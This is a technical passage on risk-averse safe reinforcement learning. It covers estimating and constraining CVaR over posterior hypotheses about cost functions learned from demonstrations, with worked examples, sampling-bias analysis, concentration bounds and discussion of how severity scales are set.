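The gradient of CVaR is therefore a weighted average of the cost gradients over the tail. A hypothesis strictly above the VaR has weight p_i/(1 − β), a hypothesis below it has weight 0, and the hypothesis at the VaR gets the remaining weight, so that the weights sum to 1. For route C at β = 0.90, the weights are 0, 0.60 and 0.40, so H1 does not affect the step, even though its posterior probability is 0.88. If several hypotheses tie at the VaR, CVaR has a kink there, and each way of splitting the remaining weight among them gives a valid subgradient.

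The planner can estimate each cost gradient from runs without knowing the transition probabilities, because θ affects only the choice of actions:

∇J_{c_i}(π_θ) = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) Φ_t^i ]

Here Φ_t^i is the discounted cost of the rest of the run, from step t onwards, under hypothesis i. Substituting this into the CVaR gradient and swapping the sums gives

∇CVaR_β(Z) = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) Σ_i q_i* Φ_t^i ]

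The inner sum is the cost of the rest of the run under the single cost function Σ_i q_i* c_i. Any standard policy-gradient method can therefore reduce CVaR if the planner gives it this tail-averaged cost function and recomputes the weights q_i* as the policy changes.

### Policy-gradient BROIL

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use this gradient to extend BROIL to continuous states and unknown dynamics. Their method, PG-BROIL, maximizes the same blend of posterior mean and CVaR, with weight λ on the mean. In terms of costs, it works as follows:

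1. Draw N hypotheses from the posterior, once, before training.
2. Run the current policy and record a batch of runs.
3. Score every run under all N hypotheses, and average over the batch to estimate each z_i.
4. Find the threshold τ. The Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is piecewise linear in τ with corners at the z_i, so it is enough to try those N values.
5. Give hypothesis i the weight p_i (λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − β)) if z_i ≥ τ, and p_i λ otherwise.
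6. Take a gradient step with the weighted sum of costs, and return to step 2.

Scoring adds computation but no runs, because the same record of the robot's behavior can be scored under every hypothesis, just as the linear program used one occupancy measure for all of them. When Javed and colleagues subtract the demonstrator's return under each hypothesis, as BROIL's second version does, the gradient for each hypothesis stays the same and only the set of hypotheses in the tail changes.

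The weights in step 5 can sum to more than 1 because they count the hypothesis at the threshold in full, while CVaR counts only the part that falls in the tail. For route C, the tail weights become 0.80 and 0.40, which sum to 1.2. With 1,000 equally weighted samples at β = 0.95, the excess is at most 2%, but with few hypotheses it can be large. A planner can avoid the error by sorting the hypotheses and filling the tail from the top until the weights reach 1.

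Javed and colleagues first tested the method with a hand-written distribution over rewards. In one task, a point-like robot heads for a goal past a gray region. Crossing the region gives a reward of 50 with probability 0.4, 40 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.2, and −40 or −500 with probability 0.05 each, for an average of +5. With a large λ the robot crossed the region, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoided it, and with a small λ it went around. Training became unstable near λ = 0, and the policy for λ = 0 had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the one for λ = 0.2. They suspect that the abrupt switch in step 5 is the cause. They also tried the entropic risk measure, which replaces the switch with smooth weights proportional to p_i e^{γ z_i}, and got similar results.

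They then inferred a posterior from a person's preferences between pairs of demonstrations, using three pairs for a trash-collecting robot and five for a two-jointed arm reaching for a target. A region of unknown value was never in the arm's way in the demonstrations, but it sometimes was in the test.

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in forbidden area | Arm: steps in unknown region | Arm: steps at target |
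|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning (copies actions) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL (imitates the demonstrated states and actions) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL (GAIL with CVaR over runs) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| PBRL (single most likely reward) | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX (posterior mean) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The comparison with Bayesian REX is the most informative, because PG-BROIL uses the same inference method and changes only the planning. For the arm, the sampled weights on the unknown region ranged from −1 to +1 with a positive mean, so the planner that used the mean entered the region and PG-BROIL avoided it. For the trash robot, the posterior mean gave about equal weight to collecting trash and to staying in the permitted area. PG-BROIL did better because some hypotheses gave staying there a negative weight,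 so a cautious planner could not earn its reward by idling. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and the other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7.

These numbers should be discounted somewhat. Javed and colleagues report results for the best λ they tried for the trash robot and for Boxing, and the arm and Boxing results come from three training runs. The standard deviation of the steps at the target is above 60, so the difference between 102.0 and 94.5 is not meaningful. In an appendix table, PG-BROIL's trash robot collects 9.2 pieces and spends 2.0 steps in the forbidden area, compared with 0.1 steps in the main table.

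The experiments also provide little evidence about how CVaR differs from the worst case. The trash robot task used 20 posterior samples at β = 0.95, which leaves one sample in the tail. In the gray-region task, the worst hypothesis had probability 0.05 and the tail only 0.04, so the tail contained only that hypothesis. Both tasks therefore tested a blend of the mean and the worst case.

### Learning a multiplier and a threshold together

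A blend does not guarantee any limit on CVaR. To enforce one, the planner can put a price μ on the constraint and adjust it during training. With the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression in place of CVaR, the Lagrangian is

L(π, τ, μ) = reward(π) − μ [ τ + Σ_i p_i (z_i(π) − τ)+ / (1 − β) − ω ]

The planner looks for the policy and τ that maximize L and the μ ≥ 0 that minimizes it. This is a primal–dual method, and each round has three updates, with a small step size η:

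- the policy improves on the reward r − μ Σ_i q_i c_i, with the current tail weights q;
- τ ← τ − η [1 − Pr(Z > τ)/(1 − β)], which raises τ while more than a 1 − β share of the posterior lies above it;
- μ ← max(0, μ + η (CVaR − ω)), which raises the price while the policy fails and lowers it while the policy has slack.

In the four-route example with β = 0.90 and ω = 0, route B has a reward of 9 and a CVaR of 0.5, and route C has a reward of 7 and a CVaR of −0.1, so the two are equally good when μ is 2/0.6, or about 3.33. Below that value the planner picks B, the constraint fails and μ rises by 0.5η. Above it the planner picks C and μ falls by 0.1η. μ therefore hovers around 3.33, and its rises and falls cancel only if the planner picks B in one round out of six. The average over rounds is then the mixture that the linear program found, but the policy from the last round may well be B, which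 fails the constraint.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, learn the threshold and the multiplier together in this way. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures, including CVaR, that can be written as an optimization over a threshold. The algorithm holds both numbers fixed, uses a standard solver such as PPO to find a good policy, collects runs, takes one gradient step on each number and repeats. At the end it returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. They prove that the relaxation is exact if, for thresholds around the best one, some policy satisfies every constraint by a margin. With an approximate solver, they guarantee convergence only to a stationary point, which need not be the best policy.

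The CVaR in their work covers the randomness of individual steps under a known cost function, averaging the costliest share of the state–action pairs that the policy visits. The inner problem is easy because the positive part applies to each step's cost, so the planner can fold it into the reward. With uncertain cost functions, the positive part applies to z_i, which is an average over whole runs, so no per-step reward reproduces it for a fixed τ. The policy update above therefore uses tail weights.

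Lee and colleagues tested the method on four simulated navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. Unconstrained PPO had average costs between 38 and 207 per episode, while their policies had an average cost of zero in all four tasks. The reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in one task, from 60.2 to 39.2 in another, and from 21.9 to 13.6 in a third, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in the fourth. Training took 5 to 10 million steps, partly because each update of the two numbers needs a nearly optimal policy.

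In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) compute the CVaR of the most recent episodes' total costs directly, without learning a threshold, and use it to adjust the multiplier. The same method works for hypotheses, since sorting their N scores gives τ exactly.

### When the penalty cannot reach the tail

A multiplier can rise indefinitely without producing a safe policy. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which is CVaR at level 0.90, for five standard safe-learning algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. This tail cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, but one algorithm had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, and a tail cost of 139.

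Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint on the navigation tasks, including a multiplier that follows the CVaR of recent episodes. Reward fell to nearly zero while the tail stayed above about 130. In simulated locomotion, where the cost is the number of steps above a speed limit, a method with a CVaR penalty kept the tail within budget on every training run in three of four tasks, compared with none of four navigation tasks. CVaR was not essential to this success, because a variant that penalized only the mean cost was also safe on every run in the two locomotion tasks where they tested it.

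Their explanation is that a tail is controllable when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Such episodes made up nearly all of the locomotion runs, but in one navigation task only 7% of episodes were safe, and in another the safe episodes earned almost no reward. They call this only an association, because every controllable task was a locomotion task. In a test with one training run per setting, they varied the number of hazards in one navigation task and found no safe setting.

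The result is in tension with Lee and colleagues' zero costs, since three of the tasks are the same. Lee and colleagues trained for at least five times as long, but they also averaged only ten episodes per policy, while Tetteh and Fleming used 100. If one episode in ten were very costly, a sample of ten would contain no such episode 35% of the time.

Little of the finding carries over to a tail over hypotheses. In that work, the learner had the correct cost function, and its policy could change how often a bad episode occurred. No policy changes the posterior probability of a hypothesis, so nothing here corresponds to the share of safe episodes. The question is whether one policy can earn a reward while keeping its excess cost, averaged over the tail hypotheses, within the limit. If the tail hypotheses together forbid every useful route, no such policy exists, and the multiplier grows without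 bound, as in the navigation tasks. Minimizing CVaR alone, without the reward, can distinguish this case from poor training.

### Run noise that looks like disagreement

The excess cost z_i is an average over all possible runs, but a planner can simulate only finitely many. Simulating M separate runs for each hypothesis gives a nested estimate, with an outer sample of hypotheses and an inner sample of runs. Each estimated z_i then contains noise, and CVaR tends to select hypotheses whose noise happened to be high.

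Take the slippery route from before, where the robot skids on 5% of runs at a cost of 10, whichever hypothesis is true, and the budget is 1. The excess cost is −0.5 under every hypothesis, so the CVaR is −0.5. With separate runs for each of many hypotheses, the estimated CVaR at β = 0.90 is about:

| Runs per hypothesis | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.47 |
| 200 | −0.2 |
| Unlimited | −0.5 |

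With 20 runs per hypothesis, the planner would reject a policy that passes under every hypothesis, because the estimates show a disagreement between hypotheses that does not exist. With one run per hypothesis, the estimate is the pooled CVaR. The bias is always towards caution, for the same reason that the pooled constraint is stricter than the constraint across hypotheses.

Scoring the same runs under every hypothesis, as PG-BROIL does, removes the problem in this example, though not in general. The skids are the same for every hypothesis, so the estimates agree and the estimated CVaR is an ordinary unbiased average. But suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, one forbids the left side and the other the right, a violation has a cost of 1, and the policy picks a side by a fair coin. The average cost is 0.5 under both, so the true CVaR is 0.5. A single shared run always has a cost of 1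 under one of them, so the estimated CVaR is 1 at any β of at least 0.5. With 100 shared runs it is about 0.54.

Sharing runs also requires the dynamics to be the same under every hypothesis. If the robot moves differently under different hypotheses, each hypothesis needs its own runs and the nested estimate is unavoidable.

Learned cost estimates add another source of apparent disagreement. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) train five neural networks to predict the same cost from different random selections of data, and penalize actions where their predictions differ. They stress that this spread reflects thin data and unstable training, and is neither the randomness of outcomes nor a tail probability. It also doesn't reflect uncertainty about which cost function is true, since all five networks learn the same one. If a planner trained one network per cost hypothesis, the spread across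 its networks would combine these training errors with the differences between the hypotheses.

### How much of the sample is in the tail

Only about (1 − β)N of N posterior samples lie in the tail. The table shows the consequences for 1,000 independent samples and a policy whose excess cost is normally distributed across the posterior, with costs in units of that distribution's standard deviation.

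| Level β | Samples in the tail | True CVaR | Standard error | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 1.755 | 0.061 | 0.003 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 2.063 | 0.078 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 2.665 | 0.145 | 0.019 |

A normal tail is relatively easy to estimate by sampling. Suppose instead that a strip has a 0.1% probability of being off limits, and that crossing it gives an excess cost of 100 if it is and −1 if it is not. At β = 0.99 the true CVaR is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 = 9.1. But there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 samples has the strip off limits, in which case the estimate is −1 and the route passes the constraint.

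The last column of the table is never negative, because the sample CVaR is too low on average. Write F(τ) for the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression under the full posterior and F̂(τ) for the same expression computed on the sample. For each fixed τ, F̂(τ) is an average over samples, so its expectation is F(τ), and

E[ min over τ of F̂(τ) ] ≤ min over τ of E[F̂(τ)] = min over τ of F(τ) = CVaR_β(Z)

The inequality holds because choosing τ after seeing the sample never gives a higher value than choosing it beforehand. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) apply CVaR to a posterior over an environment's parameters and prove a version of this inequality for rewards, in which the lowest of n samples is on average at least as high as the mean of the worst 1/n of the distribution. They draw only about 1/(1 − β) samples, so that one or two determine the estimate,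 because the resulting noise makes their learner explore. A safety constraint calls for many more samples.

For a fixed policy, the bias is small compared with the standard error. It grows when the planner uses the same sample to search over policies, because the search favors policies whose bad hypotheses happen to be missing from the sample. Suppose there are 20 equally rewarding routes, each crossing its own strip. Each strip is independently off limits with probability 2%, and a route's excess is 10 if its strip is off limits and −1 otherwise. At β = 0.95, every route has a CVaR of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 = 3.4 and should fail. With 100 samples, a route passes only if its strip is off limits in none of them, which has a probability of 13%. The chance that at least one of the 20 routes passes is 94%, and the planner will then choose a route that should have failed. Training a neural-network policy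 involves searching over far more than 20 options.

### Bounds on the true CVaR

A concentration bound turns a sample into a statement that holds with a chosen confidence 1 − δ. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, start from a classical result about samples. With confidence 1 − δ, for δ up to 0.5, the sample understates the probability of exceeding any given cost by at most

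ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

The worst distribution consistent with this moves a share ε of the probability from the lowest costs to the highest possible cost, b. The CVaR of that distribution bounds the true one. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) recovers the bound in terms of a CVaR, which is easier to read. One way to write it is

CVaR_β(Z) ≤ κ b + (1 − κ) · (sample CVaR at level β + ε), with κ = ε / (1 − β)

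If ε is at least 1 − β, the bound equals b, the worst possible cost. At 95% confidence with N = 1,000 samples, ε is 0.039. For β = 0.90, this makes κ 0.39, so the bound assigns cost b to 39% of the tail. For β = 0.95 the share is 77%. For β = 0.99 the bound equals b, and so gives no information, until N reaches about 15,000.

The number of samples needed depends heavily on b. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects the original paper's statement that the upper bound does not depend on the highest possible cost, changing "highest" to "lowest". Certifying route C, whose CVaR at 0.90 is −0.1, takes about 15,000 samples if no hypothesis can give it an excess above 0.5, and about 6.3 million if the designer can say only that the excess is at most 20.

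An older bound, which David Brown published in 2007 (he is not the Brown of BROIL), adds a margin to the sample CVaR:

(b − a) √( 5 ln(3/δ) / ((1 − β)N) )

where a is the lowest possible cost. It grows more slowly as β rises, so it can be better at high levels. At β = 0.99 it begins to say something at about 2,000 samples. But it assumes a continuous distribution, which rules out a posterior that puts lumps of probability on "forbidden" and "allowed". For costs with no upper limit, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) gives bounds that assume light tails, and for heavy tails uses an estimator that truncates extreme values.

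A chance constraint is much easier to certify. If 300 independent samples contain no violation, the violation probability is below 1% with 95% confidence, and the designer needs no value for b. To limit the size of violations, the designer must know how large they could be.

These bounds apply to samples from the correct distribution. For an approximate posterior, such as one from variational inference, Keswani and colleagues bound the error in the CVaR by δ_q/√(1 − β), where δ_q is the root-mean-square error in the approximate quantiles. At β = 0.99, this bound is ten times δ_q.

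### Fresh samples, importance sampling and correlated chains

The simplest protection against a lucky sample is to check the finished policy on hypotheses not used in training. In the example with 20 routes, the chosen route passes a check on 500 fresh samples only about 0.3% of the time. Checking takes little compute because the planner reuses the policy's recorded runs and computes one score per hypothesis, so the checking sample can be much larger than the training sample. The runs should also be fresh, because training adapts the policy to the noise in the training runs. If the planner retrains a failed policy and checks it again on the same samples, those samples gradually become training data.

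Alternatively, one can use a bound that still holds when the learner made its choice by minimizing CVaR on the same data. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives such a bound, and earlier bounds did not cover this case. Neither remedy protects against a wrong posterior, since fresh samples come from the same posterior.

Importance sampling puts more samples in the tail. The planner draws hypotheses from a distribution that favors costly ones more than the posterior does, and gives each draw a weight w_i proportional to its posterior probability divided by its probability of being drawn. It scales the weights to sum to 1 and uses them in place of the p_i in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.

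In the example of the strip that is off limits with probability 0.1%, the true CVaR is 9.1, and an estimate from 1,000 plain samples has a standard error of about 10. If the strip is off limits in half of the draws, the standard error falls to about 0.6.

A Markov chain can do this with little extra work. Instead of the posterior p_i, it samples in proportion to p_i e^{κ z_i(π)}, where κ > 0 sets how strongly the chain favors costly hypotheses. This multiplies each acceptance ratio by one more factor, and the weights are then proportional to e^{−κ z_i(π)}. However, the tail depends on the policy. Hypotheses that are costly for the shortcut may be harmless for the detour, so the planner must draw again as the policy changes. A small value of 1/Σ_i w_i², which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that the draws are worth, indicates that a few hypotheses determine the estimate.

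Samples from a chain are also correlated, because each one is a small change to the last. The proof that the sample CVaR is too low still holds, since it needs only that each sample follows the posterior, but the standard errors and concentration bounds do not hold because they assume independent samples. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically, 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and the 50 samples in the tail at β = 0.95 are equivalent to two or three. The relevant correlation is that of the tail term (z_i − τ)+. A chain may move quickly among ordinary hypotheses and still take a long time to reach the one that forbids a strip. Running several chains from different starting points helps to reveal this.

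Javed and colleagues ran their chain for 20,000 steps, discarded the first 500 and kept 20 of the remaining samples. The wide spacing makes these 20 nearly independent, but it loses most of the information in the chain. A hypothesis with posterior probability 5% is missing from 20 independent draws 36% of the time. Scoring takes little compute, so keeping a few thousand correlated samples, and counting them at their effective sample size, gives a better estimate of the tail.

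## Where the size of a violation comes from

More samples give a better estimate of the tail, but they do not make the costs in it comparable. CVaR averages excess costs from different hypotheses, which makes sense only if an excess of 1 is equally bad under each of them. Demonstrations are often not enough to determine whether it is.

### The same rule on a different scale

Multiplying a hypothesis's cost function and its budget by the same positive number k does not change which policies the hypothesis permits, because a policy satisfies k·J ≤ k·d exactly when it satisfies J ≤ d. A demonstrator who maximizes reward within the rule therefore behaves the same way for every k, so the likelihood of the demonstrations does not depend on k. The hypothesis's posterior probability does not depend on k either, unless the prior favors some scales over others.

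Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) note this in a footnote to *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, and simplify their method by fixing the budget at a chosen value and learning only the cost function. This loses nothing when the aim is to find one constraint, but a planner with a posterior has many hypotheses, and each could have its own factor.

In the four-route example, H3 has probability 0.04 and route A exceeds its budget by 20. Multiplying H3's cost function and budget by 1/20 gives these results at β = 0.90:

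| Route | Reward | Excess cost under H1, H2 and rescaled H3 | Violation probability | CVaR before | CVaR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1, −1, +1 | 0.04 | 7.4 | −0.2 |
| B | 9 | −1, +0.5, +0.025 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| C | 7 | −2, −0.5, +0.025 | 0.04 | −0.1 | −0.29 |
| D | 0 | −1, −1, −0.05 | 0 | −1 | −0.62 |

Route A now passes the CVaR constraint, so the robot takes the shortcut instead of route C. The chance constraint's results are unchanged, because rescaling never changes the sign of an excess cost. If k is the factor on H3, the CVaR planner takes A for k up to 0.075, C for larger k up to 1.5, and waits at the door for any k above that, even though the rule and its probability stay the same.

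Positive homogeneity does not prevent rescaling from changing the verdict, because the unit changes for only one hypothesis. A large enough factor makes any violation with positive probability fail the CVaR test, so a designer who wants a verdict that holds for every factor is left with the worst-case constraint.

### Yes-or-no violations

Some rules have no sizes. Let the excess cost be 1 under every hypothesis in which the policy breaks the rule and 0 under the others, and let p be the violation probability. If p is below 1 − β, the worst 1 − β share of the posterior contains all the violations and some zeros, so its average is p/(1 − β). If p is 1 − β or more, the share contains only violations, so

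CVaR_β(Z) = min(1, p / (1 − β))

This gives no information beyond p, because for any limit ω between 0 and 1, requiring a CVaR of at most ω is the same as requiring p to be at most ω(1 − β). At β = 0.90, routes A and C both have a CVaR of 0.4. A limit of 0.5 at this β is equivalent to a chance constraint at level 0.95, and a limit of 0 is equivalent to the worst-case constraint.

Giving compliance a value of its own does not change this. If a policy has an excess of −s for keeping the rule and +v for breaking it, the CVaR is at most 0 when the probability p of a violation is at most (1 − β)·s/(s + v). Choosing s and v therefore sets the level of a chance constraint.

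A rule about places is a partial exception, because a robot can break it for more or less time. If each visit to a forbidden cell has a cost of 1, the expected cost is the expected discounted number of visits, and CVaR distinguishes a robot that crosses ten forbidden cells from one that enters only one. But this scale is a convention, and it assigns the same cost to stepping onto a wet floor as to stepping into an open stairwell.

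### What demonstrations can determine

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, study experts who perform different tasks with known rewards under one shared constraint. Each expert's policy is a point in the space of occupancy measures. If every expert uses the whole budget, all the points lie on the plane c·x = d, and enough points determine the plane. The cost function c is perpendicular to the plane, so the plane determines c's direction but not its length. The lemma therefore shows that the cost function is unique only "up to scaling". Even this result requires, among other conditions, one optimal expert for every state–action pair, which would mean 14,400 experts on the earlier 3,600-cell grid.

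The lemma leaves out another ambiguity, potential shaping, which is harmless here. Potential shaping adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the cost of each action in s, where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state and s′ is the next state. Over a run these terms cancel except for the one at the starting state, so every policy's expected total cost changes by the same amount. Shifting the budget by that amount restores the original excess costs. The cost of a single state is therefore little evidence of harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a reward function that is zero everywhere and one that is not differ only by shaping.

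*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that noisy experts' behavior determines their reward except for shaping and any change in places the experts never go. The second exception matters far more for safety, because a robot's new route may run through those places. Shaping also stops being harmless if the robot's dynamics differ from the demonstrator's, because the shaping terms cancel only under the original dynamics. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that using a learned reward under new dynamics and constraints requires knowing it up to a constant. It also shows that an expert under a known constraint behaves like an unconstrained expert whose reward is r − ξc, for some ξ ≥ 0. So if the reward is also unknown, a route that nobody takes may be forbidden or merely unrewarding.

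*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the set of all cost functions that fit an expert. An action that the expert takes must cost the same as the expert's usual behavior. An unused action that would earn more reward must cost more, but the condition sets no upper limit. An unused action that would not earn more reward must not cost more. This last condition is a convention from *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which looks for the smallest constraint that explains the expert. A dangerous action that would not earn more reward therefore gets no extra cost, even though it may earn more in another task.

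Methods based on optimality conditions also leave the scale of the cost function undetermined. In the conditions that Zhang and colleagues use, the cost function always appears as a product with a nonnegative multiplier, so doubling the cost function and halving the multiplier satisfies the conditions equally well. Their neural-network version caps the multiplier at a chosen value, and the size of the learned cost depends partly on that choice.

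The multiplier measures how much reward could be gained per unit of cost by loosening the constraint slightly, not how severe a violation is. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) reports experiments in which a learner chooses controllers subject to a limit on average overshoot in centimeters. As the limit tightened from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, the best multiplier rose from 0.11 to 6.04. A centimeter of overshoot does the same harm under both limits, but a learner that used the multiplier to measure severity would rate it about 55 times worse under the tighter one.

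Yue and colleagues find a related problem with folding the constraint into the reward as a penalty. Doing so reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 400 when γ is 0.95, but a higher reward in a new environment can outweigh the penalty and make the policy unsafe.

A learned constraint can also put the unsafe region in the wrong place, which affects the size of a violation. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) analyzes which parts of an unsafe set safe demonstrations can reveal. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that safe demonstrations cannot separate the states where failure has happened from the states where it has become inevitable. A car that can no longer stop before an obstacle is in the second group. In simulation, the paper infers constraints from about 200 demonstrations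 each by an agile and a sluggish vehicle driving around the same round obstacle, and the inferred region is larger for the sluggish one. If a robot with good brakes uses the sluggish vehicle's constraint, its excess cost includes time spent in places where it is in no danger.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for building a convex set of safe behavior from demonstrations when the rewards and dynamics are unknown. A policy inside the set is provably safe, but the method doesn't measure how much harm a policy outside it would do. Kim, Swamy and colleagues object that a learner who can only mix past behavior may do very badly on a new task.

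### Where a scale can come from

Since demonstrations of obedience do not fix the scale, a designer has to get it from somewhere else.

| Source | What counts as equally bad | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Physical units | One newton or one centimeter too many | All hypotheses limit the same quantity, and harm is proportional to it |
| Share of the budget | Overspending by the same percentage | Each budget reflects how serious its rule is |
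| Bounded cost range | The costliest step under each hypothesis | The worst step does equal harm under every hypothesis |
| Ranked demonstrations | Equal gaps in reward between groups | People can judge how much worse one group is than another |
| Stakes set by people | Whatever people rate as equal | People can foresee and compare the harms |

Physical units work best when the hypotheses differ only in the budget. Suppose a gripper's force limit is 50 newtons with probability 0.88, 30 with probability 0.08 and 10 with probability 0.04. The cost is the same under every hypothesis, so by translation invariance the CVaR constraint is an ordinary limit equal to the average of the strictest 1 − β share of budgets. At β = 0.90 this is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 newtons. The chance constraint allows 30 and the worst-case constraint allows 10. Physical units do not help if one hypothesis limits force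 and another limits noise.

Dividing each cost function and its budget by the budget undoes the rescaling of H3. In both versions, route A's cost exceeds the budget by ten times the budget under H3 and is half the budget under H1 and H2, so its CVaR at 0.90 is 3.7. Fixing one budget for all hypotheses, as Gaurav and colleagues do for a single constraint, has the same effect. Dividing by the budget fails when a budget is 0, as in Zhang and colleagues' constraints, and exaggerates violations when a budget is close to 0.

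Many methods bound the cost of a step. Kim, Swamy and colleagues keep it between −1 and 1, and Yue and colleagues between 0 and a constant. A bound still allows any smaller scale, so the planner would have to scale up each hypothesis's costs until its costliest step reaches the bound. A hypothesis about scuffed floors and one about falls then have the same maximum cost per step. The bound also provides the maximum total cost that concentration bounds for CVaR require. With γ = 0.95 and step costs of at most 1, no policy can have a total discounted cost above 20.

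### Severity from ranked demonstrations

Papadimitriou and Brown try to learn severity from people. Their starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences in which a person usually, but not always, prefers the demonstration with the higher reward. The model can reproduce the order of three demonstrations and still miss that the first is far better than the other two. They therefore add a margin m:

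Pr(i preferred to j) = e^{αR_i − m} / (e^{αR_i − m} + e^{αR_j})

R is a demonstration's average reward per step, including penalties, and α sets how consistently people choose the better demonstration. With a larger m, the preferred demonstration's reward must exceed the other's by more to explain the same choice.

A person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and states roughly how the gaps between groups compare. Each pair of demonstrations from different groups counts as one comparison, so three groups of 60 give 10,800 comparisons. A Markov chain then samples which features carry a penalty and how large each penalty is. The method tries several sets of margins and keeps the ones that produce inferred gaps matching the person's ratios.

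In a navigation task, the true penalties were 10 for one region and 100 for another. Without margins, the method identified the two penalized features, while ordinary preference learning also put weight on features that should have had none. The estimated penalties improved markedly after feedback that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad. Papadimitriou and Brown ran a similar test on a simulated robot arm, with penalties of 20 and 100.

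The ranking method located a boundary for two simulated walking robots with mean squared errors of 0.07 and 0.20, against 70 and 103 for Gaurav and colleagues' method, and took about a sixth of the time. It had the advantage of receiving 100 demonstrations labeled as bad. The comparison also tests where the constraint is, not how severe a violation is.

The severity result depends on good feedback. In the navigation task, the fourfold ratio matched the ratio of the true rewards, but a person's guess might be far off. The method also needs examples of bad behavior, which are expensive or dangerous to collect outside a simulator. Averaging over steps dilutes rare events, so a penalty of 100 lowers the average by 10 in a ten-step demonstration but by only 1 in a hundred-step one. The method infers penalties, but the designer still has to choose the budget.

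People can also set the stakes directly. *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (2021) considers policymakers who may overspend a budget if the benefit is large enough. In one version the cost of overspending grows with the deficit, and in another it is a fixed one-time penalty. A robot's designer faces the same choice. A fixed penalty makes every breach equally costly, which leads back to the chance constraint, while a growing cost lets CVaR average over breaches of different sizes. Stakes set this way do not depend on the demonstrations, so a designer can inspect and correct them without running the inference again.

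### How the prior and the demonstrator model shape the tail

The hypotheses in the tail are usually those the data constrain least. Suppose that crossing a strip gains a reward of 2 and incurs an unknown penalty w, and that demonstrators cross with odds of e^{α(2 − w)} to 1, where α is their assumed rationality. If one demonstrator in a hundred crosses, w is about 2 + 4.6/α, which is 2.5 if α is 10, 6.6 if α is 1, and 48 if α is 0.1. These estimates differ only because of the assumed α, since the crossing data are the same in each case.

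If no demonstrator crosses, the data place no upper limit on w. With 20 demonstrators and α = 1, the record is 99.3% as likely under a penalty of 10 as under a penalty of 1,000, so the prior determines the posterior's upper tail. The CVaR of w at level 0.95 is about 98 with a uniform prior up to 100 and about 975 with a uniform prior up to 1,000. If the budget is 1, the robot may cross on one run in 98 under the first prior and one in 975 under the second. A chance constraint is no better, because its quantile also grows about tenfold.

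The chance constraint works better when the doubt is about whether a rule exists, because the size of an improbable violation doesn't affect it. CVaR is also more sensitive to small errors in the rule's probability. Moving posterior probability ε from a harmless hypothesis to one with excess v changes the CVaR by ε(v − VaR)/(1 − β). For route A, raising the probability of H3 by one percentage point adds 2.1 to the CVaR and leaves the VaR unchanged.

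### The argument that VaR is more robust

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, use this sensitivity to argue against CVaR in general. They treat risk measurement as two steps, estimating a distribution and then applying a risk measure to it, and ask how much the result changes if the data change slightly. On 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio, VaR at level 0.99 was $8.887 million and CVaR was $9.291 million. By their formula, adding one loss of $20 million raises the CVaR by about $1.1 million, or 12%, and the increase grows without limit as the loss grows, while the effect on VaR is bounded.

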